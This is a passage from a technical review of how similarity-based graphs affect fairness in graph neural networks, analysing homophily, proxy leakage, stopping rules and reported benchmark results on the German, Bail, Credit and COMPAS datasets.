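| *h*, with *k* = 10 | Multiplier, neighbours only | Multiplier, self included | Correct guesses, neighbours only |
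|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 62% |
| 0.73 | 1.45 | 1.69 | 77% |
| 0.90 | 2.53 | 2.71 | 90% |

The threshold matters for a network that blends a person's value with the neighbours' values. GraphSAGE can keep the person's value separate from the neighbours' average, so even a weak average adds evidence. At *h* = 0.60, the best combination of the two would be right 72% of the time, compared with 67% for the GCN's blend. The same graph can therefore strengthen the group signal for one GNN and weaken it for another.

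The condition appears in two papers. *FMP* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2022) proves that GCN-like averaging on random graphs increases bias if $(\nu_1-\nu_2)^2\min(\zeta_1,\zeta_2) > 1$. Here $\nu_1-\nu_2$ is the factor by which the gap between the group means shrinks, and $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ are the average numbers of links in the two groups, including self-links. With equal groups, the left side of the inequality is the square of the multiplier for a GCN. *Beyond Fixed Depth* (Hevapathige, Wijesinghe and Zehmakan, 2025) derives the same expression in studying how well a GCN can separate two classes, rather than two demographic groups.

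Jiang and colleagues measure bias with an upper bound on the mutual information between the features and the sensitive attribute, because the exact quantity is intractable. They conclude that bias grows with the graph's density and number of nodes. The second conclusion assumes a fixed density, so each node gains neighbours as the graph grows. It doesn't carry over to a kNN graph, where *k* can stay the same as the table grows. In their simulations, higher sensitive homophily generally led to a larger increase in the statistical parity gap. Their results on observed social graphs were less uniform. On one Pokec graph, where 95% of edges join people from the same region, the gap was 1.5 points for an MLP and 3.5 for a GCN. On a graph of basketball players, where 72% of edges join people from the same group, the gaps were 22.4 and 23.7, a difference within the variation between runs.

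*BeMap* (Lin, Kang and colleagues, 2023) gives a different answer. According to its theorem, averaging draws each node towards the centre of its own group, and does so faster when nodes have more neighbours. The theorem has no homophily threshold because it holds the group centres fixed. In the calculation above, the centres move towards each other whenever edges cross between groups, and they coincide at *h* = 0.5. The theorem therefore describes a nearly completely segregated graph better than one like Bail.

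In their experiment, they trained an MLP and a GCN on another Pokec graph without the sensitive attribute, froze the first layer of each, and tried to predict the attribute from that layer's output. The predictor assigned everyone to the majority group when it used the MLP's output, but with the GCN's output it was much more accurate for minority members with mostly minority neighbours. But the edges in this graph are friendships, which can carry information that isn't in any column.

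### Unequal groups, many neighbours and several layers

When the groups differ in size, one round of averaging multiplies the gap between them by $h_0 + h_1 - 1$, not 2*h* − 1, where $h_0$ and $h_1$ are the shares of same-group neighbours in the two groups. In a table with a 90:10 split and random edges, $h_0$ is 0.9 and $h_1$ is 0.1, so the gap vanishes, as it should, even though *h* is 0.82. If both groups have the same average number of neighbours, this factor equals the corrected homophily, (*h* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *c* is the chance level.

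That fraction is about 0.53 for German and 0.06 for Bail. At 0.53, four neighbours are enough for the noise to shrink more than the signal, and German clients have 44 on average. Bail defendants would need hundreds but average 34. Credit customers average 96, which is enough under either estimate of the graph's homophily. These figures are only rough, because the number of neighbours varies widely in all three benchmarks and the classifier mostly receives the same columns that determined the edges.

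Lee, Shin and Kim (2025), in *Disentangling, Amplifying, and Debiasing*, measured the distance between groups in the original features and in the output of a GNN. It rose from 0.95 to 1.10 on Bail and from 2.46 to 4.45 on Credit. The calculation also predicts an increase, although distances between features and between network outputs are not strictly comparable.

The assumption that everyone has the same mix of neighbours fails most badly. In a graph built from a single weak proxy, *h* is 0.60. Under this assumption, 1,000 neighbours would give a multiplier of 6.3 and make the group almost certain. But the proxy predicts the group only 69% of the time, and neighbour averages can't be more accurate than that. This is because a woman whose income is typical of men has mostly male neighbours, so adding more of them strengthens the wrong prediction. More neighbours reduce the noise in *m*(*g*),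 but they don't reduce the overlap between women and men in G. The condition is therefore best used for modest *k*, with the accuracy of the best prediction from G as an upper limit.

Adding layers has a similar limit. According to Hevapathige and colleagues, each additional layer multiplies the ratio of gap to noise, so two layers at *h* = 0.90 and *k* = 10 would multiply it by 7.4. Their result assumes that the values remain independent from layer to layer, and they acknowledge that real GNNs deviate from this assumption. Similarity graphs deviate from it a lot, because two people who are both similar to a third tend to be similar to each other. Ana's neighbours, Beth and Dora, are also neighbours of each other, so the second layer mostly averages the same people again.

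### Columns that turn into proxies

The savings account is an example of a column that becomes a proxy only after averaging. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) observed this in real tables and called it sensitive attribute leakage in *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage*. They computed each column's correlation with the sensitive attribute before and after averaging the columns over the graph. On the German dataset, some correlations changed a good deal, and one column that was initially unrelated to sex became highly correlated with it. On the Credit dataset, the correlations hardly changed.

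They then hid the four columns most correlated with the sensitive attribute, measuring the correlations either before or after averaging. The table gives the statistical parity gap in points.

| Hidden columns | German, MLP | German, GCN | Credit, MLP | Credit, GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.26 | 35.17 | 11.85 | 12.86 |
| Top four before averaging | 8.25 | 11.39 | 11.50 | 12.00 |
| Top four after averaging | 6.58 | 8.29 | 11.50 | 12.00 |

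For the GCN on German, choosing columns by their correlations after averaging cut the gap by a further 3.1 points. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that deciding which columns to hide must account for the averaging. But the same choice cut the MLP's gap by 1.7 points, and an MLP does no averaging. Part of the improvement must have another cause, perhaps that the second set of columns was better to hide. The table has only 1,000 people and no spread is reported for these results, so the correlations are stronger evidence for leakage than the changes in the gap.

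Kose, Mateos and Shen (2025), in *Unlearning Algorithmic Biases over Graphs*, connect such correlations to predictions. For a linear classifier, they prove that the difference between the groups' average scores is at most a constant times ‖ρ‖, the length of the vector of correlations between the sensitive attribute and each column. (The scores are the numbers that the classifier later turns into yes or no.) In the notation of their theorem,

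$$\Delta_{SP}^{raw} \;\le\; \frac{c\,\sigma}{\lambda\sqrt{pq}}\,\lVert\rho\rVert,$$

after one simplifies the terms that involve group sizes. Here *p* and *q* are the groups' shares of the table, σ is the standard deviation of the features, *c* limits how strongly any one person can pull on the weights in training, and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. Since λ is usually small, the bound can be far larger than any gap one would see in practice. It guarantees that the gap disappears if the correlations do, but says little about its size otherwise.

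For a GNN, one has to compute ρ from the averaged columns, because averaging over neighbours mixes the values of different people and can change the correlations. In the savings example, the correlation with sex is 0 before averaging and approaches 0.6 as the number of neighbours grows. Kose and colleagues argue that averaging leaves the correlations equivalent because it is a linear operation. The savings example shows that this can't be right in general, and the changes that Wang and colleagues measured on German also contradict it.

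A second bound relates ‖ρ‖ to the edges. It includes the term

$$\alpha_1 = \left|\,1 - u_0 - u_1\right|,$$

where $u_0$ and $u_1$ are the shares of people in each group who have at least one neighbour from the other group. On a Pokec graph these shares are 10% and 17%, so α₁ is about 0.74. But α₁ is close to 1 both when almost nobody has such a neighbour and when almost everybody does. In a similarity graph with dozens of neighbours per person, the second case is common, and the bound then gives no useful limit.

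Kose and colleagues' experiments support the link between correlations and gaps. The researchers removed the influence of selected columns from a trained graph model. On German, removing the five columns most correlated with sex reduced the statistical parity gap from 34.7 to 9.5 points, while removing five random columns left it at 32.6. Accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout. On Bail, removing four correlated columns reduced the gap from 9.6 to 6.8 points.

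### Labels that spread along the edges

Label spreading needs no classifier features. It replaces C with the neighbours' labels, whose average estimates the share of good outcomes among people with similar graph features. If repayment rates differ between the groups, these averages will too.

Turning an average into a yes-or-no decision can widen the gap between groups. Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women repaid past loans, and nine in ten of each person's neighbours are of the same sex. A lender approves an applicant if most of nine labelled neighbours repaid. The expected share of neighbours who repaid is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58% for a man and 42% for a woman. The lender then approves about 69% of men and 31% of women, a gap of 38 points, compared with 20 points in the labels.

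The equal opportunity gap is also 38 points if, within each sex, repayment is unrelated to the graph features. A woman who would repay then has the same neighbours, on average, as a woman who would not. With very many labelled neighbours, the lender would approve everyone whose graph features are more typical of men. If G predicts sex correctly 93% of the time, the lender would approve 93% of men and 7% of women.

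Some methods also use the neighbours to correct recorded labels. Sulaiman and Roy compute a disagreement score for each person, the weighted sum of $(y_i - y_j)^2$ over that person's neighbours, and treat a high score as a sign that the label may be wrong. If Beth repaid but both her neighbours, Ana and Dora, defaulted, her repayment would look like an error. The score is part of a method designed to improve fairness, but by itself it counts against anyone who does better than similar people. *Fairness Constraints in Semi-supervised Learning* (2020), an earlier paper, leaves the similarity graph unchanged. It spreads labels over a graph that connects everyone, with closer pairs weighted more heavily, and adds a constraint that limits how strongly the classifier's output can vary with the sensitive attribute.

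Labels also matter to a GNN that never passes them along edges. Loveland and Koutra (2024), in *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness*, analyse a GNN trained on data in which the label and the sensitive attribute always coincide. They then compare two new people who have the same true label but belong to different groups. The gap between their scores is proportional to

$$\frac{1 + d\,(2\ell - 1)}{1 + d\,(2\bar\ell - 1)},$$

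where *d* is the number of neighbours, ℓ is the share of the two people's neighbours who have their label, and $\bar\ell$ is the usual share in the graph. With ten neighbours and a usual share of 0.7, people with a share of 0.9 face a gap 1.8 times the usual one. At a share of 0.1, the gap is 1.4 times as large as usual and favours the opposite group. In experiments, Loveland and Koutra found fairness losses of up to 24% on real graphs when people's neighbourhoods differed from those seen in training, especially for people surrounded by the other label in a graph where most neighbours share one.

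### Differences in the number of neighbours

The number of neighbours each person has can also carry group information. Threshold graphs give the most neighbours to people with common records, so people in larger groups, or in groups whose members are more alike, tend to have more neighbours.

A GCN can pick up group information from the edges even when everyone has the same features. Suppose all five loan applicants have a column that contains the number 1. An MLP learns nothing from it, but the GCN's normalisation turns Ana's 1 into 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/√15 = 0.92 and Dora's into 1/5 + 4/√15 = 1.23. The column now shows that Dora is a hub. If women had more neighbours than men, it would partly reveal sex, even though the original column is the same for everyone. A plain average would leave the column unchanged. *Networked Inequality* (2023) identifies a related effect in link prediction, where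 the task is to guess missing edges, and finds that GCNs with this normalisation are biased towards well-connected nodes within each group.

Plain averages have a different weakness because they are noisier for people with few neighbours. Suppose a column has the same mean in both groups and a standard deviation of 2, and a lender approves people whose neighbour average is at least 1 above that mean. If men have 16 neighbours each, their averages have a standard deviation of 0.5 and about 2% of men are approved. If women have four each, the standard deviation is 1 and about 16% are approved. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the number of neighbours. If the cut-off were below the mean, a smaller share of women than men would be approved.

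Fewer neighbours can also mean less accurate predictions. In the analysis by Hevapathige and colleagues, a node's classification improves in proportion to its number of neighbours when nearly all of them share its label. When the neighbours' labels are evenly mixed, their signals cancel and extra neighbours make the classification worse. A group whose members have fewer neighbours could therefore have a lower rate of correct approvals, and so a larger equal opportunity gap, even if its features were the same as other groups'.

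For this reason, some recent methods consider more than whether an edge joins members of the same group. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) looks for same-group edges that are well placed to spread information, based on the number of neighbours at each end and whether the edge belongs to a triangle. The triangle criterion may not single out many edges in a similarity graph. In the loan applicants' kNN graph, for example, all six edges belong to triangles.

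Marey, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily*, tested the effect of graph structure on a larger scale, though for link prediction. They generated 1,024 graphs for each of three settings, modelled on political blogs, Facebook friendships and scientific co-authorship, and varied the group sizes and the preference for same-group links. For each graph, they measured homophily and other differences between the groups, such as the difference in their average number of neighbours, divided by the overall average. Fairness depended strongly on graph structure, and methods designed to improve fairness remained sensitive to these other differences even among graphs with the same homophily.

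## Are classifiers less fair with a computed graph than without one?

On the German, Bail and Credit graphs, classifiers that use the edges mostly show larger gaps between groups than classifiers that ignore them. It is hard to say how much larger, because the gap depends heavily on when the researchers stop training. In the most direct comparison, part of the result comes from a network that predicted the same class for everyone.

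### An MLP and a GCN on the same tables

Qian and colleagues trained an MLP and a GCN five times on each of the three tables, using different random seeds. The figures below are percentages, or percentage points for the gaps, with standard deviations. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 50%.

| | Accuracy | AUC | ΔSP | ΔEO |
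|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, MLP | 71.36 ± 1.35 | 72.45 ± 0.75 | 7.25 ± 6.35 | 3.28 ± 3.16 |
| German, GCN | 71.52 ± 1.17 | 73.79 ± 2.09 | 36.67 ± 11.62 | 28.78 ± 9.54 |
| Bail, MLP | 88.13 ± 0.62 | 90.69 ± 0.74 | 0.76 ± 0.54 | 4.42 ± 0.33 |
| Bail, GCN | 84.49 ± 1.26 | 88.76 ± 1.30 | 7.43 ± 0.91 | 4.31 ± 0.96 |
| Credit, MLP | 76.91 ± 1.94 | 71.36 ± 0.50 | 2.26 ± 4.51 | 1.78 ± 3.56 |
| Credit, GCN | 73.58 ± 0.84 | 67.61 ± 0.27 | 11.47 ± 1.56 | 9.61 ± 1.63 |

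The statistical parity gap is at least five times as large with the graph as without it on all three tables, and accuracy is no better on German and lower on Credit and Bail. The equal opportunity gap also grows on German and Credit, but not on Bail. Qian and colleagues suggest that edges based on feature similarity may add noise that makes predictions less fair. One of the two fairness-oriented GNNs, FairGNN, had a ΔSP of only 1.78 on German, so their claim that the MLP beats both on every measure is too strong.

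On Credit, the MLP's ΔSP and ΔEO each have a standard deviation twice the mean, which looks odd. The standard deviation of five non-negative numbers (dividing by five) can be at most twice their mean, and it reaches that limit only when four of them are zero. So the MLP apparently had no gap in four runs and a gap of about 11.3 points in the fifth.

A classifier has no gap if it gives everyone the same prediction. In the Credit table, 23,364 of the 30,000 customers did not default, so predicting "no default" for everyone is right 77.88% of the time. If four runs had that accuracy and the fifth was 4.85 points lower, the mean would be 76.91 and the standard deviation 1.94, as reported. The F1 score, another measure of accuracy, is also consistent with this.

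In the one run where the MLP did distinguish between customers, its results were therefore close to the GCN's:

| Credit | Accuracy | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, fifth run (reconstructed) | 73.0 | 11.3 | 8.9 |
| GCN, average | 73.6 | 11.5 | 9.6 |

The rule for ending training explains how this could happen. A network trains in epochs, or passes through the data, and researchers keep the version from whichever epoch does best on a separate validation set. Qian and colleagues consider only epochs whose accuracy, AUC and F1 come within about 10% of the best values, and pick the one with the smallest sum of ΔSP and ΔEO. An epoch in which the network predicts "no default" for everyone has a sum of zero. Its accuracy and F1 are high because most customers don't default, and its AUC can be high too, because the scores may rank customers well even if every score falls on the same side of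 the cut-off. So the rule selects such an epoch whenever one qualifies. On Credit, the MLP seems to have had a qualifying epoch of this kind in four of five runs, and the GCN in none.

The German comparison has a milder version of the same problem. Given that 70% of the clients are good risks, the reported accuracy and F1 imply that the MLP approved about 92% of clients and the GCN about 72%. A lender that rejects only 8% of its clients can't have a very large gap, since ΔSP would be about 27 points even if every rejected client were a woman. If the scores have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread for both sexes, an MLP that rejected as many clients as the GCN would have a gap of between 15 and 20 points. That is still well below the GCN's 36.67, so the graph does seem to matter here, but by less than the reported fivefold difference suggests.

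Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Wang, Zhao and colleagues studied how columns turn into proxies. Before they hid any columns, their GCN had a larger ΔSP than their MLP, but only by six points on German and one on Credit.

### A tenfold difference between two GCNs

In 2026, Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues reported a ΔSP of 3.71 for an ordinary GCN on German, about a tenth of what Qian and colleagues found. They used the GCN only as a baseline for a new fairness method and did not test an MLP.

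Two benchmark studies give more figures for a GCN with no fairness correction. *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares ten fairness methods on seven graphs. *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (Sasaki, 2025) introduces new graphs of people in sources such as Wikidata and also tests Bail and Credit.

| ΔSP of a plain GCN | Selection rule | German | Bail | Credit |
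|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | smallest gaps among epochs with near-best accuracy, AUC and F1 | 36.7 | 7.4 | 11.5 |
| Dong and colleagues | lowest validation loss | 32.4 | 8.5 | 20.6 |
| Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues | best combined score for accuracy and small gaps | 3.7 | 9.1 | 7.5 |
| Sasaki | highest accuracy | – | 8.3 | 3.8 |

The four studies report nearly the same gap on Bail. On Credit, the largest gap is more than five times the smallest, and on German it is almost ten times the smallest.

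The selection rule is the likeliest cause of the difference on German. Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues keep the epoch with the highest value of

$$\text{BACC} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(100-\Delta_{EO}) + (100-\Delta_{SP})\right],$$

where BACC is the balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies among good and bad risks. A classifier that approves everyone has a BACC of 50 and no gaps, so it scores 150. The GCN of Qian and colleagues had a BACC of about 65, judging by its accuracy and F1, and would score only about 132. This rule would therefore pass over a network like theirs even for one that had learned nothing.

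The GCN that Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues selected scores 153 on its average test results, three points more than approving everyone. It did reject some clients, roughly a third if 70% of the test clients were good risks. But its AUC was only 60.78, against 73.79 for the GCN of Qian and colleagues, and an epoch with so low an AUC would probably have missed Qian and colleagues' 10% margin. Both teams favoured fair epochs, but Qian and colleagues first required good ranking, whereas Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues let small gaps between groups make up for poor ranking.

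Tuning may have contributed to the difference. Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues fixed the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, at 0.01 and trained for at most 100 epochs. Qian and colleagues also tried 0.001 and 0.0001. Nobody seems to have varied these settings separately on German, so how much they contributed is unknown.

How the data are split into training and test sets matters less. Suppose the test set is a quarter of the 1,000 German clients and includes about 77 women. With an approval rate of 70%, chance alone would give the difference between the sexes' approval rates a standard deviation of about 6 points. Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues average over five random splits, which reduces the standard deviation to about 3. The choice of splits can easily change the order of methods that differ by a few points, but it can't explain a difference as large as that between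 37 and 4.

Studies must be using different versions of the Credit graph, because Qian and colleagues list 1,421,858 edges, Sasaki 304,754 and Dong and colleagues 200,526. Some differences in edge counts are harmless. Sasaki's figure for Bail is exactly twice the original, which is consistent with counting each edge once in each direction, but doubling can't account for a sevenfold difference. The different versions may also explain the two conflicting values for Credit's sensitive homophily, 0.89 and 0.96.

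Sasaki's figure for Credit shows that a GCN, like the MLP, can have a small gap because it hardly rejects anyone. The GCN's accuracy was 78.15%, barely above the 77.88% from predicting "no default" for everyone. Picking the most accurate epoch on this table tends to select a network like this.

### How much the stopping rule matters

Sasaki measured the effect of stopping rules systematically. The benchmark combines eight training methods (one plain and seven intended to improve fairness) with four kinds of GNN and three stopping rules, which pick the epoch with the best accuracy, the best F1, or the best mixture of accuracy, F1 and small gaps. Sasaki then divided the variation in the results among the three choices using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a total among contributors. For Bail and Credit together, the shares were:

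| Measure | Training method | Kind of GNN | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 43.7% | 2.4% |
| ΔSP | 55.1% | 6.5% | 38.4% |
| ΔEO | 12.3% | 39.2% | 48.5% |

The stopping rule hardly affected accuracy, but it accounted for more of the variation in ΔEO than the training method did, even though most of the methods were designed to improve fairness. A reader who compares only accuracies would not notice that two studies had stopped training differently.

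Qian and colleagues show the same thing with a single method. They trained NIFTY, the fairness method of Agarwal and colleagues, on the German graph and applied three stopping rules from earlier work. Choosing the fairest epoch above fixed accuracy thresholds gave a ΔSP of 2.58, and choosing the lowest validation loss gave 8.16, both with 69.20% accuracy. Choosing the highest AUC gave a ΔSP of 5.55 with 61.60% accuracy. On Bail and Credit, the three rules gave ΔSP values within about a point of one another. Qian and colleagues also found that the original NIFTY experiments used one rule for NIFTY and another for its competitor FairGNN, so the comparison between them partly reflects the stopping rules.

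Qian and colleagues use the same rule for every classifier, which removes this inconsistency but doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In the Credit results, this rule selects a constant classifier for the MLP and an informative one for the GCN. Reporting the share of people each classifier approves would help, as would moving the cut-offs so that both approve the same share before comparing their gaps.

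### Who the edges connect

Qian and colleagues divide people into four types by sensitive attribute and label, which gives ten types of edge, and list the share of each. Adding up the shares of the edge types that join people from the same sensitive group gives the sensitive homophily, and label homophily can be calculated the same way from edges that join people with the same label.

| | German | Bail | Credit |
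|---|---|---|---|
| Edges within a sensitive group | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Chance level | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Edges between people with the same label | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Chance level | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

The heading for the eighth edge type in Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues' list is a misprint. It repeats the ninth heading, which describes edges between people from different groups. The only combination missing from the list is two people from group 1 with different labels, so the eighth type must be that one. Taking the heading literally gives 0.72 for German and 0.46 for Bail, which is below chance. The figures they computed separately, 0.80 and 0.53, support the correction.

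In the German graph, edges join people of the same sex far more often than chance would, but people with the same credit risk hardly more often. Averaging over neighbours therefore strengthens the signal of sex and does little to help predict risk, which fits the GCN's large gap and unimproved accuracy. In Bail, by contrast, the edges are informative about the label and almost unrelated to race.

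Credit is less clear because its graph has different versions. Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues report that 67% of its edges join people with the same label, close to the 66% expected by chance, while the figure is 74% based on counts from Qian and colleagues.

Dong and colleagues included a classifier that uses the graph's edges but no node features. It relies on DeepWalk, which describes each person by a set of numbers learned from random walks along the graph.

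| | AUC, DeepWalk | AUC, GCN | ΔSP, DeepWalk | ΔSP, GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 56.9 | 67.4 | 10.4 | 32.4 |
| Bail | 87.2 | 84.6 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| Credit | 53.6 | 62.6 | 6.7 | 20.6 |

On Bail, the edges alone predict the label slightly better than the GCN does with both edges and features. On German and Credit, the edges alone predict the label only a little better than guessing, yet the predictions differ between the groups by 10.4 and 6.7 points, respectively. Some of the difference on German may be due to chance because its test set is small.

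### Why the gap rises on Bail

On Bail, ΔSP rises from 0.76 for the MLP to 7.43 for the GCN. This increase is hard to explain by homophily, because Bail's edges are barely segregated by race and averaging over about 34 neighbours per person should weaken the group signal.

The answer depends mostly on the labels. Qian and colleagues counted positive labels for 41.4% of one racial group and 33.9% of the other, so a classifier that made no errors would have a ΔSP of 7.5 points. The GCN's gap is almost exactly that, and the other studies found similar gaps. The MLP's small gap therefore needs explaining, rather than the GCN's larger one.

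If a classifier has the same true and false positive rates in both groups, its ΔSP is the gap in the labels multiplied by the difference between those two rates. Accuracy and F1 imply true and false positive rates of about 74% and 3% for the MLP, and 79% and 12% for the GCN. With equal rates in both groups, either classifier would have a ΔSP of about 5 points. The GCN's actual ΔSP is about 2.5 points higher, and the MLP's is more than 4 points lower. The MLP must therefore have made different errors in the two groups, which happened to offset the gap in the labels. The stopping rule favours epochs in which this happens.

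On Bail, the equal opportunity gap was 4.42 for the MLP and 4.31 for the GCN, so by that measure the graph made almost no difference. Whether the higher ΔSP counts as harm depends on whether one accepts the labels as fair. The labels are defendants' recorded outcomes, and if policing or prosecution affected one group more than the other, a classifier that reproduces the gap in the labels reproduces that difference too.

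### Did the classifiers see the sensitive attribute?

These experiments would show leakage through proxies only if the researchers had removed the sensitive attribute from both the features and the edges. Agarwal and colleagues kept it among each person's node features, and part of NIFTY's training involves flipping its value between 0 and 1 and teaching the network to represent the person the same way. Qian and colleagues ran NIFTY on the same tables, so their MLP and GCN probably received the attribute too.

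An MLP that already has the sex column can't learn anything new about sex from edges. The GCN's larger gap on German must therefore come from how it uses the information. Averaging may remove much of the variation between individuals within each sex, which would make the remaining difference between the sexes count for more in the scores. But if a lender has deleted the column, the edges may be an important source of information about sex.

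The sensitive attribute may also have directly influenced which edges were drawn. The Bail edges reflect demographic similarity as well as criminal records, but with a homophily of 0.52, race can't have had much influence on them. Sex is more likely to have influenced the edges in German. In the graph of Agarwal and colleagues, 80% of the edges joined people of the same sex, compared with only about 60% in the nearest-neighbour graphs that De Oliveira and Berton built from a version of the same table with scaled columns. This gap could come from differences in scaling, the choice of columns or the threshold rule, or from the direct use of sex in the distances.

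The GCN that Wang, Gu and colleagues trained without the sensitive attribute in its features still had gaps on Bail and Credit similar to those of the GCNs above. Some information about the attribute therefore reaches the classifier, but this result doesn't show whether it comes from the edges or from the other columns.

### Three rules for choosing neighbours

If edges affect fairness, drawing them differently should change the gaps. De Oliveira and Berton compared the usual kNN graph with the mutual version and a sequential one, which connects the people with the fewest edges first so that hubs don't form. They used three tables: German; a sample of 10,000 people from the Adult census data, where the task is to predict high income; and 6,172 defendants from COMPAS, a US dataset on reoffending.

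In each repetition, they used label spreading to fill in the 90% of training labels they had hidden. They then trained LightGBM, a classifier made of decision trees, on the real and filled-in labels together. The graph could therefore affect the final predictions only through the filled-in labels. They measured fairness mainly by the disparate impact ratio, the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable predictions divided by the other group's. A ratio of 1 means equal rates. The table gives averages over 30 repetitions.

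| Ratio of favourable predictions | In the true labels | kNN | Mutual kNN | Sequential kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 0.60 | 0.772 | 0.760 | 0.780 |
| Adult, sex | 0.36 | 0.644 | 0.646 | 0.661 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.84 | 0.766 | 0.779 | 0.767 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.80 | 0.831 | 0.848 | 0.834 |
| German, age | 0.84 | 0.932 | 0.955 | 0.946 |
| German, sex | 0.90 | 0.951 | 0.981 | 0.977 |

The usual kNN graph has the lowest ratio in five of the six rows, but never by more than 0.03. Its average ratio over all the rows is 0.816, compared with 0.828 and 0.827 for the other two setups. Its AUC is slightly higher, at 73.3% compared with 72.5% and 72.8%. A second measure averages the differences between groups in true and false positive rates, and its values are 0.091, 0.088 and 0.091, in the same order. On German, where each test set has only 200 people, a difference of 0.03 could be chance.

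De Oliveira and Berton attribute the kNN graph's lower ratios to unequal numbers of neighbours, which give the better-connected group more influence when labels spread. In every row, the graph with the largest difference in average number of neighbours between the groups does have the lowest ratio. But those differences are small, at most 4% of the average for the kNN graphs. In five of the six cases, the disadvantaged group has more neighbours in the kNN graph, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the advantaged group dominates. The mutual graph also has a higher ratio than the sequential one in all four rows for COMPAS and German, despite larger differences in neighbours.

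Segregation doesn't explain the results either. In every graph, the share of edges that connect members of the same group is within about three percentage points of its chance level, and the three rules produce nearly the same share. So the edges in all the graphs carry very little group information. The experiment has no baseline without a graph, such as LightGBM trained on the 10% of real labels alone, so it can't show whether any of the graphs made the predictions less fair.

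### Neighbours and edge weights on COMPAS

In *Fairness dynamics in graph neural networks*, Chatterjee and Venkatesh (2026) also used COMPAS, comparing only African-American and Caucasian defendants. They built kNN graphs with 5, 10 and 20 neighbours, using unweighted edges and two kinds of similarity weight. On each graph, they ran a GCN, a GraphSAGE network and a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. They tested every network both with its initial random settings and after training.

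| | AUC | ΔSP, 5 neighbours | ΔSP, 20 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, trained | 75% | 19.1 | 17.7 |
| GAT, trained | 75% | 17.9 | 16.7 |
| GAT, untrained | 59% | 3.3 | 2.6 |

These results are for unweighted edges. The untrained GCN had gaps of about 7 points and an AUC of 49%, no better than guessing. Chatterjee and Venkatesh rightly warn against taking the small gaps of untrained networks as a sign of fairness, because predictions unrelated to the outcome tend to be unrelated to race as well. The MLP that gave every Credit customer the same prediction is an extreme case.

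They conclude that larger neighbourhoods reduce the gap slightly. For the trained networks in the table above, the reduction is one to two points, while the confidence intervals are typically about 12 points wide. Some of the intervals are also clearly wrong, since they exclude their own estimates. For example, the untrained GCN has an AUC of 0.493 but an interval from 0.606 to 0.675. The effect of the number of neighbours is therefore too small for this experiment to establish.

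They also report that the choice of edge weights made no real difference. For the GAT and GraphSAGE, almost all the estimates are identical under all three weightings, in some cases to six decimal places. The few exceptions, among the GAT's equal opportunity gaps, repeat values from nearby rows and look like copying errors. Training with different weights would almost certainly change the last digits, so these two networks probably never used the weights. This fits their formulas. GraphSAGE takes a plain average of the neighbours and the GAT computes its own weights, so neither formula includes weights supplied with the edges. Only the GCN results test the weighting. With 20 neighbours, the GCN's ΔSP was 17.3 and 18.6 points for the two similarity weights and 17.7 without weights, again a small difference compared with the intervals.

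A gap of 17 to 19 points is large compared with the gap in the labels. In de Oliveira and Berton's version of COMPAS, the share of defendants who did not reoffend differs by about 10 points between Caucasian defendants and everyone else. But turning scores into yes-or-no decisions can widen a gap even without a graph. Chatterjee and Venkatesh did not train an MLP on the same columns, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the edges.

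## How does splitting the features isolate what the graph transmits?

An MLP trained on the same columns would have given Chatterjee and Venkatesh a baseline, but it wouldn't have shown how much information about race the edges carry. When the same columns determine the edges and feed the classifier, that information can reach the predictions through the edges or directly through the classifier's inputs, and the size of the final gap doesn't show which route it took.

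Suppose a lender's table includes income, which partly predicts sex. A classifier that receives income can already treat women and men differently. Adding edges based on income may hardly change the gap in treatment, because the edges repeat information the classifier already has. The lender might conclude that the graph is harmless, then withhold income from the classifier as a precaution but keep the graph. The gap could remain almost the same.

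The German, Bail and Credit graphs have this overlap. So does de Oliveira and Berton's experiment, where the final classifier also received the columns that determined the edges.

After a feature split, the graph features (G) and the classifier features (C) no longer share any columns. If the classifier's predictions depend on a column in G, that dependence must come through the edges or through columns in C that correlate with the G column. Training the same classifier without edges shows how much of the dependence comes through C alone.

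### The procedure

1. Set aside the label and the sensitive attribute, and divide the remaining columns into G and C.
2. Scale the columns in G and use them to draw the edges, for example by linking each person to the *k* nearest others.
3. Train a GNN on this graph, with C as the node features.
4. On the test set, record ΔSP, ΔEO, accuracy, AUC and the share of people approved.
5. Repeat with many random seeds and many divisions into training and test sets.

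In the first step, all the columns that one-hot coding creates for housing must go to the same side. If "owns a home" were in G and "rents" in C, the two sets would share most of the information about housing despite having no column in common. For the same reason, a column computed from others, such as the ratio of debt to income, should go to the same side as those columns. Ordinary correlations between the two sides can remain. The test needs them, because a neighbour average can only carry information from G if C depends on G.

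Medical researchers have used a similar layout for years. In *Spectral Graph Convolutions for Population-based Disease Prediction*, Parisot, Ktena and colleagues (2017) built population graphs whose nodes are patients' brain scans and whose edges reflect similarity in characteristics such as sex, age or hospital. The GCN received only measurements from the scans as node features. They wanted to improve diagnosis by giving the network context that the scans lacked. A fairness audit can use the same layout to measure how much that context contributes to differences between groups.

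### Six versions of one experiment

Running the procedure once produces a gap, but explaining it requires comparing six versions, or arms, of the experiment. Most of the arms have precedents outside fairness research, but the combination is a proposal rather than an established protocol.

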